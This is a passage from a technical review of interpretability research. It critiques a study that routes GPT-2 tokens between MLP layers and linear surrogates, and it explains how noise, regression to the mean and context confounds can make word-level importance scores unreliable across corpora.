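The small penalty ($\lambda = 0.01$) keeps the solution stable when some inputs are nearly redundant. The formula has an exact solution, so fitting the surrogate doesn't require a training run that might stop too early.

In GPT-2 Medium, replacing most layers with surrogates raised perplexity only slightly. The increase was 1.6% for layer 8 and less than 3% for each of layers 4 to 18. Replacing the last layer raised perplexity by 12.3%, and replacing the first was catastrophic. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so a rise of 1.6% to 3% means that the average loss rose by about 0.016 to 0.03.

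The cost at a single position $i$ is

$$\delta_i = L_{\text{lin}}(i) - L_{\text{full}}(i)$$

where $L_{\text{full}}$ is the loss with the original MLP and $L_{\text{lin}}$ the loss with the surrogate. This is an ablation score in which the surrogate is the replacement, so it measures the importance of the nonlinearity and not of the layer as a whole. A positive $\delta$ means that the nonlinearity helped. A word's score is the average of $\delta$ over its occurrences. Since the model predicts the next token at each position, the score of "since" reflects how well the model predicts whatever follows "since".

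At layer 12, the median $\delta$ was 0.003 and the 95th percentile was 0.45, so the nonlinearity makes almost no difference at a typical position but a large difference at a few.

Balogh then trained a gate to choose between the surrogate and the MLP at each position. The gate is a logistic regression on the layer's input, and it picks the surrogate when

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot x + b)}} > 0.5$$

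with its own $w$ and $b$. In GPT-2 Medium that takes 1,025 numbers. For training, Balogh labelled a position as safe for the surrogate if its $\delta$ was at or below the median, and as needing the MLP otherwise.

The gate separates the two groups only slightly better than chance. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random safe position above a random position that needs the MLP, was between 0.54 and 0.61, compared with 0.50 for guessing. The gate could still send 25% to 56% of positions to the surrogate in the GPT-2 models while raising perplexity by less than 1%. Most mistakes have almost no effect because most values of $\delta$ are close to zero.

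### The function-word reading

To see what the gate had learned, Balogh compared its direction $w$ with a label for whether each token was a function word. The correlations ranged from 0.18 to 0.62 across the layers of GPT-2 Medium, and reached 0.70 in other models. This suggested that function words inherently need nonlinear processing. But the published correlations are absolute values, so we can't tell from them whether the gate sent function words to the MLP at every layer or did the opposite at some.

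A more direct check is to predict $\delta$ itself. Balogh tried this on 50,000 tokens using 13 features of each, including its frequency, part of speech and position, whether it was a piece of a longer word, and how uncertain the model was about the next token. Together the features explained 0.2% of the variance in $\delta$ at layer 1, 1.3% at layer 12 and 0.8% at layer 23. The correlation between $\delta$ and function-word status was 0.002 at layer 1 and 0.05 at layer 23.

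Function words correlate at up to 0.62 with the gate but hardly at all with the quantity the gate is meant to predict. This is possible because the gate predicts that quantity badly. A classifier that is barely better than chance can depend heavily on one weak cue, and a strong correlation with that cue then reflects the classifier more than what it classifies. Interpreting a probe or a gate by what its direction correlates with runs into the same problem, even with only one dataset.

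The function-word interpretation therefore failed on the original corpus. Balogh describes it as a correlation that "evaporated on new text", but the cross-corpus test used a list of individual words, including content words such as "life" and "side". The study doesn't report the correlation between the gate and function words on any new corpus.

The regression is good evidence that these features can't predict $\delta$ at a single position, but weaker evidence that words don't differ on average. In the earlier example, items accounted for only 1.3% of the variance between single observations, but their averages were still reliable with enough text. The 13 features also don't fully identify the word. They would treat "since" and "because" almost alike, so a difference between those two words would count as unexplained.

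### Separating the word from its context

Balogh also tried to split the gate's input into a part that comes from the word and a part that comes from its context. If $x_i$ is the MLP's input and $e_i$ the token's embedding, including its position, then the context part is $c_i = x_i - e_i$. Balogh trained one gate on each part and one on the full input:

| Layer | AUC, full input | AUC, context only | AUC, word only | Share of the full gate's above-chance AUC that the word-only gate keeps |
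|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.536 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 92% |
| 12 | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.568 | 86% |
| 23 | 0.609 | 0.605 | 0.567 | 61% |

Balogh concludes that context carries virtually all of the signal and that the word adds nothing. The claim about the word is right in a narrow sense, because giving the word to a gate that already has the context changes the AUC by at most 0.004. With 50,000 positions, each AUC has a standard error of about 0.003, so this difference could easily be noise.

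But giving the context to a gate that already has the word also adds only 0.003 at layer 1 and 0.011 at layer 12. Before the experiment, one would have called routing contextual if the context gate matched the full gate and both did far better than the word gate. Only layer 23 meets this criterion. At layer 1 and at layer 12, which the word-list test used, the word and the context seem to carry much the same weak signal.

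The two parts could carry the same signal because $c_i$ still contains information about the word. Earlier MLP layers read the embedding and add functions of it to the residual stream, and attention heads can copy information from a position back to itself. All of this counts as context when we subtract only the original embedding. Balogh records the MLP's input after layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, so if the subtraction used the unscaled embedding, some multiple of the embedding would also remain in $c_i$. The two parts pointed in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35. Balogh interprets this as context overwriting the word, but a leftover multiple of the embedding could also contribute.

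The published table also has a "Token Type" column, with AUCs of 0.545, 0.579 and 0.607, which the paper doesn't explain. If these come from a gate given only the word, or the category of word, at each position, then word information alone matched the full gate at all three layers, which would undermine the conclusion about context. But the column may mean something else, or its AUCs may come from a gate that Balogh tested on the data it was trained on. Balogh could explain these AUCs in one sentence, and they matter more than any other numbers in the table.

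For a cleaner split, one could subtract from each input the average for that word at that layer, estimated on separate text. The remainder reflects only how occurrences of the same word differ, so a gate that still works on it must be using context.

### The selected words on new text

The cross-corpus test is the most direct part of the study. Balogh scored words at layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium on the WikiText-103 test set and selected those with an average $\delta$ above 0.05 over at least 10 occurrences. This gave a "No-Fly" list of 221 tokens that should never skip the MLP. Balogh then scored the same tokens on other Wikipedia articles, from the WikiText-103 training set, and on LAMBADA, a collection of passages from fiction:

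| | Other Wikipedia articles | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Selected words found | 149 of 221 | 100 of 221 |
| Still above 0.05 | 47 (31.5%) | 22 (22.0%) |
| Below zero | 40 (26.8%) | not reported |
| Correlation with the original scores | 0.041 | −0.062 |
| 95% interval for the correlation | −0.12 to 0.20 | −0.26 to 0.14 |

The intervals are not in the paper. They come from Fisher's formula and assume that the words are independent.

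Fewer than a third of the words on the list kept their status, even on text of the same kind. For more than a quarter, the nonlinearity now seemed to do harm on average. If the scores accurately measured a fixed property of words, most of the words should have kept their status.

In Balogh's examples, the score of "side" fell from 0.42 on Wikipedia to 0.08 on LAMBADA, "on" from 0.37 to 0.06, and "since" from 0.37 to 0.15. The words that survived were generic ones such as "about", "make" and "life", with much lower scores than before.

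The scores for "side", "on" and "since" fell sharply, but all three are still above the study's threshold of 0.05, so the words kept their status. Their scores fell towards the average, as the top scores in any noisy list do when measured again.

Balogh also describes the list as worse than random on LAMBADA, because the correlation there is negative. But with only 100 words, a correlation of −0.062 is consistent with a true value of zero or 0.1, so it doesn't show that the list does worse than chance. The data also don't show that the list does worse on fiction than on Wikipedia. The retention rates differ by 9.5 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −2 to 21, which includes zero.

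### How much noise alone could explain

A single occurrence can push a rarer word's score over the threshold. If a word occurs ten times and nine of those occurrences have a $\delta$ of zero, a $\delta$ just above 0.5 on the other one puts the word's average above 0.05. About 5% of positions at layer 12 have a $\delta$ above 0.45, so ten random positions include at least one of them about 40% of the time. Negative values will sometimes cancel the large one, but many words could be on the list because of one unusual sentence.

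The retention and flip rates also suggest that the selected words looked like any other words on new text. On the other Wikipedia articles, 31.5% of the selected words scored above 0.05 and 26.8% scored below zero. A normal distribution with a mean of 0.028 and a standard deviation of 0.045 would give about those shares. That mean is within the expected range for all positions, where the average $\delta$ should be between 0.016 and 0.03, judging from how much worse the model does with the surrogates. The estimate is rough because averages of skewed values aren't normally distributed. The actual rates for unselected words would be a better baseline, but Balogh doesn't report them.

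Noisy scores would produce almost the same result even if words did have a fixed need for nonlinearity, so this result doesn't rule one out. Suppose the selected words originally averaged 0.15, the overall average is 0.02 and the reliability is 0.12, as it would be for ten occurrences in the running example. Regression to the mean alone would bring the selected words' average down to $0.02 + 0.12 \times 0.13 = 0.036$ on new text, which is close to the estimate of 0.028.

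The correlations have the same weakness. Nobody has published the reliability of these word scores, but we can borrow the 1.3% that the 13 features explained at layer 12 as a guess at how much of the variance is due to the word. Selection matters too, because Balogh computed the correlations only over the 221 words above the threshold. The list doesn't come with the number of words that were eligible, so the effect on the spread is unknown. Halving it is a reasonable guess, since keeping anywhere from the top 10% to the top 40% of normally distributed scores has roughly that effect. If every word's need for nonlinearity were perfectly fixed, the correlations to expect would be:

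| Occurrences of each word on each corpus | All eligible words | Selected words only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

The measured correlation on Wikipedia was 0.041, with an interval up to 0.20. This result rules out a perfectly fixed property only if the words typically occurred about 50 times or more in each corpus. The cross-corpus analysis used 50,000 tokens, so a word had to make up 0.1% of the text to occur 50 times. Few words are that common, so most of the 221 probably occurred less often. If they occurred 10 or 20 times each, a perfectly fixed property would give a correlation of about 0.041.

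All of this assumes that word identity accounts for 1.3% of the variance, which is a borrowed figure. If the true share is 5%, ten occurrences give a reliability of 0.34, and the expected correlation among the selected words rises to about 0.18, which is close to the limit. If the true share is below 1.3%, the test was even less able to detect a fixed property.

Several details of the study make the scores noisier than you would expect from the number of occurrences. Wikipedia articles are long, so 50,000 tokens cover few of them, and a word's occurrences will often share an article. The paper also sets no minimum number of occurrences for a word to count as found on the second corpus. Such losses are usually computed by replacing the MLP with the surrogate at every position in the same run. If that was done here, the $\delta$ at "since" also includes the effect of the replacement at earlier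 words, which reaches "since" through later attention layers.

The comparison within Wikipedia is the best clue that noise played a large part. If Balogh is right that only context matters, words would still have different averages on Wikipedia, because each tends to occur in its own kinds of sentence. With enough text, those averages should be similar in two samples of Wikipedia articles, so the scores should correlate well. They should correlate poorly mainly when the kind of text changes. Noisy scores would easily produce a correlation near zero between two Wikipedia samples, but dependence on context wouldn't either, unless words barely differ in the contexts that matter.

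LAMBADA has a further problem. The surrogate matrix was fitted to Wikipedia text, so on fiction $\delta$ measures the need for nonlinearity plus any error from that mismatch. In a separate experiment, Balogh replaced layers 10 to 13 together. Before any retraining, this raised perplexity by 17.9% on Wikipedia and 36.7% on LAMBADA, which means average loss rose nearly twice as much on LAMBADA. A threshold of 0.05 therefore doesn't mean the same thing on the two corpora. Refitting the surrogate on some fiction before scoring the words would remove most of this difference.

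### What the result supports

A routing list built this way does not transfer. An engineer who wanted to skip the MLP for all but 221 listed words would find that most of those words had no special need for it in the next batch of articles. The list is useless whether it came from noise or from a real pattern in one corpus.

Balogh goes further and calls routing by word a dead end, adding that the correlations leave "no room for ambiguity". The study's own gates make this doubtful. At layer 12, the word-only gate had an AUC of 0.568 and the full gate 0.579, so if the full gate is useful, a lookup table of words might be nearly as good. This would be easy to check by training the word-only gate on Wikipedia and measuring perplexity on fiction. The context-only gate should be tested the same way, because only the word list was tested on a second corpus and there is no evidence yet that the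 context gate would do better there.

The gates for word and context and the 13-feature regression cover three layers of GPT-2 Medium, and the cross-corpus test covers one, although the abstract presents the negative result as coming from six models and three corpora. The six models are evidence about how much is lost when an MLP layer is replaced. An effect is also hard to find at layer 12, because the nonlinearity there matters so little on average. At layer 23, the average $\delta$ is about 0.12, at least four times as high, so differences between words might be easier to measure if the noise doesn't grow as fast.

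None of this supports returning to the function-word interpretation, which failed on the original corpus for separate reasons. It is still an open question whether individual words differ in how much they need the nonlinearity on average and, if so, whether those differences persist across kinds of text.

### Measurements that would separate noise from context

The missing measurements are easy to make because GPT-2 Medium is small and the text is free. A word that occurs 10 times in 50,000 tokens should occur about 1,000 times in 5 million. The WikiText-103 training set has 117.9 million tokens, and Balogh used all of it for a fine-tuning experiment in the same paper.

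The first step would be to split those 5 million tokens in half, keeping each article whole, and correlate the scores of all eligible words across the halves. If the correlation is still near zero with about 500 occurrences per word in each half, words do not differ much in their average need for nonlinearity, and Balogh's conclusion holds in its strongest form. If it is high, the 221-word list was too noisy to test anything, and the next step is to score the same words on as much fiction, with a surrogate fitted to fiction. A high correlation between the Wikipedia and fiction scores would mean that words have a fairly stable need for nonlinearity, while a low one would mean that the differences found on Wikipedia depend on the kind of text.

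Plotting the cross-corpus correlation against the number of occurrences would also help. If noise is the only problem, the correlation should climb along the Spearman–Brown curve towards 1 as words become more frequent, but if context is the problem, it should level off well below 1. Common words may differ from rare ones in other ways, so it's better to use only common words and vary how many of their occurrences go into the average.

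Reporting the same figures for words that missed the threshold would give a baseline for both the 31.5% and the 26.8%. To test directly whether context determines $\delta$, one could subtract each word's average $\delta$ and measure how well a gate predicts the remainder on new text. If the gate does no better than chance, the remaining variation may be close to unpredictable rather than determined by context. Balogh grouped 15,000 tokens into 20 clusters by their activations, and at all three layers the spread of $\delta$ within clusters was far larger than the clusters' averages. This is consistent with $\delta$ being mostly noise at any single position, however the tokens are grouped.

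### Balogh's later papers

Balogh's original paper recommends cross-corpus validation as standard practice, but neither of the two follow-up papers repeats the word test on a second corpus. The first follow-up, *The Discrete Charm of the MLP* (Balogh, 2026), returns to function words, examining the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small on 500,000 tokens of WikiText-103. This time the measure is the size of the difference between the MLP's output and that of its linear surrogate, so it reflects how nonlinear the computation is rather than how much the nonlinearity helps prediction.

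Balogh treated each of eight neurons as either on or off and looked for combinations that were more common at slightly nonlinear positions than at nearly linear ones. The strongest, with one neuron on and the other seven off, was 41 times as common there, typically on the tokens "a", "and", "is" and "the". Another, 14 times as common, typically occurred on "he", "she" and "it". Balogh compares the layer to a soft part-of-speech tagger.

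This doesn't contradict the earlier paper, since the model, layer and measure are all different. But it also links grammatical categories to nonlinearity on a single corpus, and it hasn't had the test that the earlier claim failed. The later paper does show that random sets of neurons and an untrained model lack the same structure, which is good evidence that training produced it. These controls don't show whether the grammatical labels would fit the neurons on fiction or code.

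Balogh also looked for the structure in larger models and didn't find it clearly. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, though, the check used neurons with the same index numbers as in GPT-2 Small. Neuron 2123 in one model has no connection with neuron 2123 in another, so the failure doesn't show whether those two models have the structure. Balogh acknowledges in the appendix that each model needs its own search.

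The third paper, *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), shows how fragile such labels can be even when the corpus stays the same. This April paper returns to the last layer of GPT-2 Small, using 512,000 tokens of WikiText-103. Both follow-ups count how many of seven usually active neurons are active at each position. In the March paper, the positions where none of the seven was active were function words such as "a", "the" and "to". In the April paper, paragraph breaks and rare word fragments were prominent at those positions, while function words and punctuation dominated the positions where all seven were active.

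Function words probably moved from one end of the scale to the other because the definition of "active" changed slightly. Both papers used the same layer and corpus, but the March paper required an activation above 0.1, while the April paper required an absolute value above 0.1, which also counts activations below -0.1. The share of positions with none of the seven active fell from 2.3% to 0.1%.

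Balogh improved the statistics in the April paper by computing confidence intervals from 10,000 resamples of whole 1,024-token sequences. The same procedure would have given each word on the 221-word list its own interval, and many of those intervals would probably have included the overall average. Balogh lists the use of a single model and a single corpus among the paper's limitations, and says that the neurons' roles may not hold for dialogue, code, poetry or legal text.

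### Stable layers and routing by word in other models

As of December 2026, nobody else seems to have repeated the word test either. The closest study, Whipp's *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026), scores layers rather than words. Whipp fitted exact linear surrogates to all 12 MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160m and llama-160m, and measured the share of variance in each layer's output that the surrogate explains. In GPT-2, the share ranged from 0.22 to 0.996. Whipp did this on Wikipedia, *Moby-Dick* and a book of mathematical puzzles, using about 15,000 tokens from each. The layers' shares on Wikipedia had correlations of 0.95 to 0.99 with their shares on the other two texts in all three models.

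The contrast with 0.041 is largely due to reliability. Each layer's score uses all 15,000 tokens, whereas a word's score may use ten. Whipp measured the sampling error by computing each score on five separate stretches of Wikipedia text. The standard deviation averaged 0.024 between stretches, compared with about 0.27 between GPT-2's layers, so the reliability is about 0.99. The correlations are close to the highest possible with this much noise. There are only 12 layers per model, but even the lowest correlation, 0.95, has a 95% interval of 0.83 to 0.99.

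How linear a layer is therefore seems fairly stable, at least across three kinds of English prose. Part of this stability may come from a single direction that dominates the layer's output on any text, which would keep the surrogate's score high. In layer 2 of GPT-2, the surrogate explains 99.6% of the variance, but nearly all of that variance lies along one direction, and the surrogate explains only 16% of the variance in the median output feature.

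Explained variance also differs from $\delta$. In the first layer of llama-160m, the surrogate explains 96% of the variance and still raises perplexity by 76 points. Whipp repeated the perplexity test on *Moby-Dick*, where replacing that layer raised perplexity by 72 points. The increase changed more for two other layers, from 40 points to 57 in llama-160m and from 56 to 31 in Pythia-160m. So the effect of removing the nonlinearity on perplexity can vary a good deal with the text even when the surrogate's fit hardly changes.

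Word identity can be a good guide to a related selection, that of the experts a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Parallelism*, tabulated which experts DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses for each token in a set of chatbot conversations, then predicted that a token would always use its most frequently used experts. The median F1 score, which is 1 when the predicted and actual experts match exactly, was 1.00 in layers 1, 6 and 11 and 0.83 in layers 16, 21 and 26. If they tested the predictions on the same conversations, rare tokens inflate these scores, because a token that occurs once always matches its own entry in the table. They report that the pattern also holds in other scenarios, and they use the table to decide which device should handle each token.

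*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) disputes that this choice is independent of context. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" went to mostly the same experts in everyday text and in code at the first layer, but the overlap shrank in later layers. The paper's explanation is that early layers work on something close to the token's embedding, while later layers work on a residual stream to which attention has added information from other tokens.

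Neither result shows that Balogh is wrong about words, because choosing an expert is a different decision from choosing between an MLP and its surrogate. But they do suggest that the answer could depend on depth, and that a test at layer 12 of 24 can't replace one near the embedding. The 13 features explained less at layer 1 than at layer 12, which counts against a strong effect there, but no one has built a word list for any layer other than 12 and tested it on a second corpus.

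## How context can make a word appear to have a fixed property

A few words on the 221-word list, such as "about" and "life", kept their status on new text. Balogh attributed this to "residual statistical correlation rather than a genuine token-level property". The two differ because a word's average score can be well above zero, and stay the same on every new sample of similar text, even if the word itself has no effect.

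### A word's average includes its contexts

Take one occurrence $i$ of a token type $w$, in a context of kind $k$. Context here means anything in the surrounding text that affects the score, such as the topic, the previous word or the token that comes next. The simplest model of the score is

$$s(i) = \mu + a_w + b_k + \varepsilon_i$$

where $\mu$ is the overall mean, $a_w$ the effect of the token type, $b_k$ the effect of the context and $\varepsilon_i$ noise. Let $p_D(k \mid w)$ be the share of the word's occurrences in dataset $D$ that fall in context $k$. Averaging over those occurrences gives

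$$S_w(D) = \mu + a_w + \sum_k p_D(k \mid w)\, b_k + \bar{\varepsilon}_w(D)$$

These are the three parts of a score from the start of the report. The fixed part is $\mu + a_w$, the sum is the part that depends on the dataset, and the last term is sampling error. The sum is the average effect of the contexts in which the word happens to occur in $D$. If two words $w$ and $v$ have the same effect of their own, then apart from noise their scores differ by

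$$S_w(D) - S_v(D) = \sum_k \big[p_D(k \mid w) - p_D(k \mid v)\big]\, b_k$$

This difference comes only from the contexts in which each word occurs, and it disappears if both words have the same mix of contexts.

Suppose two contexts have effects of 0.4 and −0.2, and $\mu$ and $a_w$ are both zero. A word that occurs in the first context 75% of the time and in the second 25% of the time scores $0.75 \times 0.4 - 0.25 \times 0.2 = 0.25$. In another dataset, where it occurs in the first context only 25% of the time, it scores $0.25 \times 0.4 - 0.75 \times 0.2 = -0.05$. The sign flips even though the model is the same and the word itself has no effect in either dataset.

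More text from the first dataset would not reveal the mistake. With 100 independent occurrences and no other noise, the standard error is about 0.026, so a score of 0.25 is nearly ten standard errors above zero. A significance test would correctly show that the average is positive on this kind of text, but it would be wrong to conclude that the word needs the component.

The formula also assumes that a context affects every word equally, which isn't quite true of real models. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, added a term for particular combinations of word and context. They applied the extended formula to the internal representations of six language models, using words such as "walk" that can be a noun or a verb, and nouns that can be a subject or an object. The word accounted for 19% to 38% of the variation between occurrences, its grammatical class for 1% to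 3%, and the combination of the two for 2% to 8%. The other 56% to 72% came from the rest of the context. To keep noise out of these figures, they estimated each part on two halves of the data and counted only what the halves had in common.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) reports a similar result for the next token. Near the end of most models, 79% to 91% of the variance was between positions with the same next token. Both studies describe representations, so the variance in importance scores may divide differently. But if combinations of word and context matter for importance too, even "the effect of the word" is an average over contexts, and a claim about it should specify which ones.

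### What agreement within and across datasets can reveal

The differences between words' scores have four possible sources. Let $V_w$ be the variance from the words' own effects, $V_p$ the variance from contexts that accompany the words in both datasets, $V_d$ the variance from contexts specific to one dataset, and $V_e$ the variance from noise. If the sources are unrelated and about equally large in both datasets, the expected correlations are

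$$r_{\text{within}} = \frac{V_w + V_p + V_d}{V_w + V_p + V_d + V_e}, \qquad r_{\text{across}} = \frac{V_w + V_p}{V_w + V_p + V_d + V_e}$$

A researcher can estimate the correlation between two samples of one dataset from split halves. With variances of 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.25, this correlation is 0.80, and the correlation between datasets is 0.32. Dividing 0.32 by 0.80 removes the effect of noise and gives 0.40, the share of the real differences that persists across datasets.

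| Agreement within a dataset | Agreement across datasets | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Statistical residue |
| Low | Low | Noise, so the test needs more text |
| High | High | A real token effect, or contexts that accompany the word everywhere |
| Low | High | Shared texts or shared errors |

Like residue, any change between datasets that affects words unequally can produce high agreement within a dataset and low agreement across datasets. A different replacement value for mean ablation is one such change.

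The same comparison works for neurons. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measured how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output in six models, on nine kinds of text including mathematics, medicine and code. Of the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer, two samples of the same kind of text shared 58% to 74%, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. The gap is too large to be noise, so the neurons' contributions depend on the kind of text, but this comparison doesn't show whether the words or their contexts cause this.

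High agreement across datasets is harder to interpret. "York" follows "New" in almost any collection of English text. If every token after "New" scores 0.4, "York" will score close to 0.4 everywhere, even if the word has no effect of its own. The correlation across datasets depends on the sum $V_w + V_p$, so we can't use it to tell whether the word or its usual context produces the score.

In *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026) used the average attention that each token pays to every other to predict the average representations of the 1,000 most common tokens. These predictions were more accurate at every layer than running each token through the model on its own, and the advantage grew with depth, so a token's average representation reflects its typical context. The method also worked when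 they estimated the attention on one corpus and tested the predictions on another. The typical contexts of common words are probably similar enough across corpora to produce some agreement by themselves.

A word can also carry the effect of its usual contexts into new ones. Houghton and colleagues describe how English speakers drop a final "t" or "d" more often in words that usually come before a consonant, even when the next sound is not a consonant. A language model could similarly learn a word's usual contexts in training and store them in the word's embedding. This would be a real token effect in that model because, unlike residue, it would persist when the word appeared in an unfamiliar sentence.

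### Separating words from their contexts

One test is to put the same word in contexts that differ in a known way. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports a small example with "bank", once after "muddy river" and once after "The central". The two sets of experts that processed the word had a Jaccard index of only 0.14 at two routing steps and 0.33 at a third. This suggests that the choice of experts depends on the word's meaning, but the example has only one pair of phrases and doesn't compare two phrases about rivers. If two such phrases had an equally low index, the result would not be evidence that meaning affects the choice.

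The opposite test puts different words in the same context, for example by replacing "because" with "since" in the same sentences. If the score is a change in loss, the next token should stay the same as well. Doing both tests gives a crossed design, in which every word occurs in every context. Here are some invented scores:

| | Context 1 | Context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| "because" | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| "since", if any difference on natural text was residue | 0.4 | −0.2 |
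| "since", if the word has an effect of its own | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| "since", if the effect depends on the combination | 0.6 | −0.4 |

When the contexts have equal weight, the first and last rows have the same average, so comparing only the averages would miss the difference between the words.

Some swapped sentences will be odd, and a model may process odd text differently. Reweighting avoids this by using natural text. The researcher sorts a word's occurrences by context, computes the average score $\bar{s}_{wk}(D)$ in each, and combines these averages using the same shares $q(k)$ for every word and dataset:

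$$S_w^q(D) = \sum_k q(k)\,\bar{s}_{wk}(D)$$

With equal shares, the word in the two-context example scores 0.10 on both datasets and no longer flips. But equal weighting reduces precision. If 95 of a word's 100 occurrences are in one context and 5 in the other, the equally weighted score is only about as precise as an ordinary average of 19 occurrences. If the word never occurs in one of the contexts, the method fails. It also corrects only for contexts that the researcher thought to label.

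Matching controls for properties that correlate with the one being studied. For example, rare words tend to be longer and often split into more tokens. When Bayat Makou and colleagues compared circuits for common and rare tokens, they used only lower-case tokens and gave each frequency range the same distribution of character lengths.

*FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether language models judge grammar less accurately when the sentences contain rare words. After exact matching on the number of tokens, accuracy was still 2.7 percentage points lower for the rarest words, so length didn't explain the drop. But exact matching kept only 20.7% of the sentence pairs, and those may not be typical of the rest. Comparisons should also account for position, since a word near the start of a text has less context before it than one near the end.

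### A depth effect that came from spaces

A dataset also determines which tokens the model has to predict. In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show how this can make early layers look specialised for mathematics. They used 300 passages from GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems with solutions, and 300 from Wikipedia. They disturbed either the first or the last third of a model's layers by moving each layer's output 20% of the way towards its average at that position, then measured the fall in accuracy. In the main experiment, they compared the model's top prediction with the token three places ahead, not the next one.

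Write $D_E(G)$ for the fall in accuracy on GSM8K after disturbing the early layers, $D_L(G)$ for the late layers, and $D_E(W)$ and $D_L(W)$ for the same quantities on Wikipedia. Their measure is

$$I = [D_E(G) - D_E(W)] - [D_L(G) - D_L(W)]$$

A positive value seems to mean that mathematics relies especially on early layers. It was positive in all three main models, but the result changed when Li and colleagues separated the kinds of target token:

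| Targets included | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.025 | +0.043 | +0.042 |
| Whitespace only | +0.518 | +0.822 | +0.716 |
| Content words only | −0.008 | −0.008 | −0.002 |
| All except whitespace | −0.025 | −0.033 | −0.013 |
| All, with Wikipedia's mix of targets for both | −0.012 | −0.012 | +0.007 |

The values for numbers, punctuation and function words were also negative in all three models, so the positive result came entirely from whitespace.

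Disturbing the late layers made the models predict a single space at 70% to 91% of positions in GSM8K, whatever the target. Almost by accident, this raised accuracy on whitespace from about 2% to between 79% and 95%. Because whitespace makes up 8% to 9% of the targets there, disturbing the late layers seemed to do little harm on mathematics, which made the early layers look more important by comparison. On Wikipedia, the models usually predicted a comma or "and", and whitespace makes up less than 3% of the targets.

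Li and colleagues attribute the misleading result to the different mixes of targets. Their own breakdown supports a slightly different account. Let $\pi_G(\tau)$ and $\pi_W(\tau)$ be the shares of target type $\tau$ in each corpus, and let $\Delta_G(\tau)$ and $\Delta_W(\tau)$ be the early fall in accuracy minus the late fall for that type. If accuracy is averaged over tokens, then

$$I = \sum_\tau \pi_G(\tau)\big[\Delta_G(\tau) - \Delta_W(\tau)\big] + \sum_\tau \big[\pi_G(\tau) - \pi_W(\tau)\big]\Delta_W(\tau)$$

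Only the second sum comes from the difference in mix. It was 0.006 in Qwen, −0.010 in Llama and −0.001 in Gemma. The first sum was 0.021, 0.051 and 0.045, in the same order. Most of the effect therefore arose because whitespace targets responded differently in the two corpora. In the two-context example, only the shares of the contexts change between datasets, but here the effect of a context changes too.

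Reweighting both corpora to the same mix of target types can miss this problem, depending on the mix. The result reverses in two of the three models with Wikipedia's mix, but stays positive in all three with GSM8K's. Scoring each target type separately exposes the problem without requiring a choice of mix.

Replication offered little protection against a misleading result. The positive result appeared in all five models tested because they all had to predict the same kinds of text. Matching the positions of whitespace targets didn't remove the whitespace effect, which was still between 0.45 and 0.79. Li and colleagues also used the tokenizer alone to flag other pairs of corpora as risky. Across the five pairs at medium or high risk, 14 combinations of model and pair gave a positive result, and all 14 results reversed without whitespace.

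Few studies score predictions three tokens ahead, so this result is better evidence that the problem can occur than that it is common. But a smaller version of the problem appeared with ordinary next-token prediction and a different disturbance. In five models, content words had values of 0.009 to 0.015. The undisturbed models predicted more content words correctly in GSM8K than in the other corpus, so the disturbance could make more of those predictions wrong. When Li and colleagues matched the share of correct predictions across the two corpora, the values fell to between −0.003 and 0.003, and none was clearly different from zero. Prior accuracy is therefore worth matching, along with frequency, length and position.

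### A previous-token head on ordinary text

Labels for attention heads can depend on context in the same way. Earlier researchers studied how Pythia-160M, a small language model, picks the right name to complete a sentence. They described its head 2.6 as a previous-token head, meaning one that attends to the token just before the current one. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent analyse the head again, and its experiments didn't consistently show this pattern. Haklay's team then checked 150 examples from the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of them.

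With 150 examples, the 95% interval is about 34% to 50%, so the head does something else much of the time on this kind of text. The label may still usefully describe a tendency, since 42% could be far higher than the figure for most heads. Haklay and colleagues don't give the same percentage for the original name sentences. A figure close to 100% there would mean that the label was accurate for that dataset and the mistake was to extend it to other text, while a figure of about 42% would mean that the label was too strong from the start.

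### Where the token does matter

The choice of experts in a mixture-of-experts model gives a useful contrast, because the token itself has a large effect. Hayashi, Mukunoki and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation*, used something close to a crossed design. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which uses 8 of 256 routed experts for each token in each layer, write 851 complete answers to a request for a sorting function in C. They grouped the programs that compiled to identical assembly code, lined up their tokens and compared the experts at matching positions. These are the average Jaccard indices, where chance would give 0.016:

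| Layer | Same token, same group | Same token, different groups | Different tokens, same group | Different tokens, different groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.828 | 0.709 | 0.087 | 0.101 |
| 14 | 0.618 | 0.485 | 0.223 | 0.223 |
| 20 | 0.597 | 0.437 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| 38 | 0.616 | 0.401 | 0.207 | 0.118 |

At layer 0, a different token reduces the overlap from 0.828 to 0.087, while a different group of programs reduces it only to 0.709. At every layer shown, having the same token matters more than being in the same group, so the table doesn't support Hayashi and colleagues' conclusion that context dominates in the middle layers. But every program sorts integers in response to the same prompt, so the contexts hardly vary and the design probably understates their effect. In programs that branched from a shared beginning, the overlap for identical tokens fell from 0.578 just after the branch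 to 0.294 after 200 more tokens.

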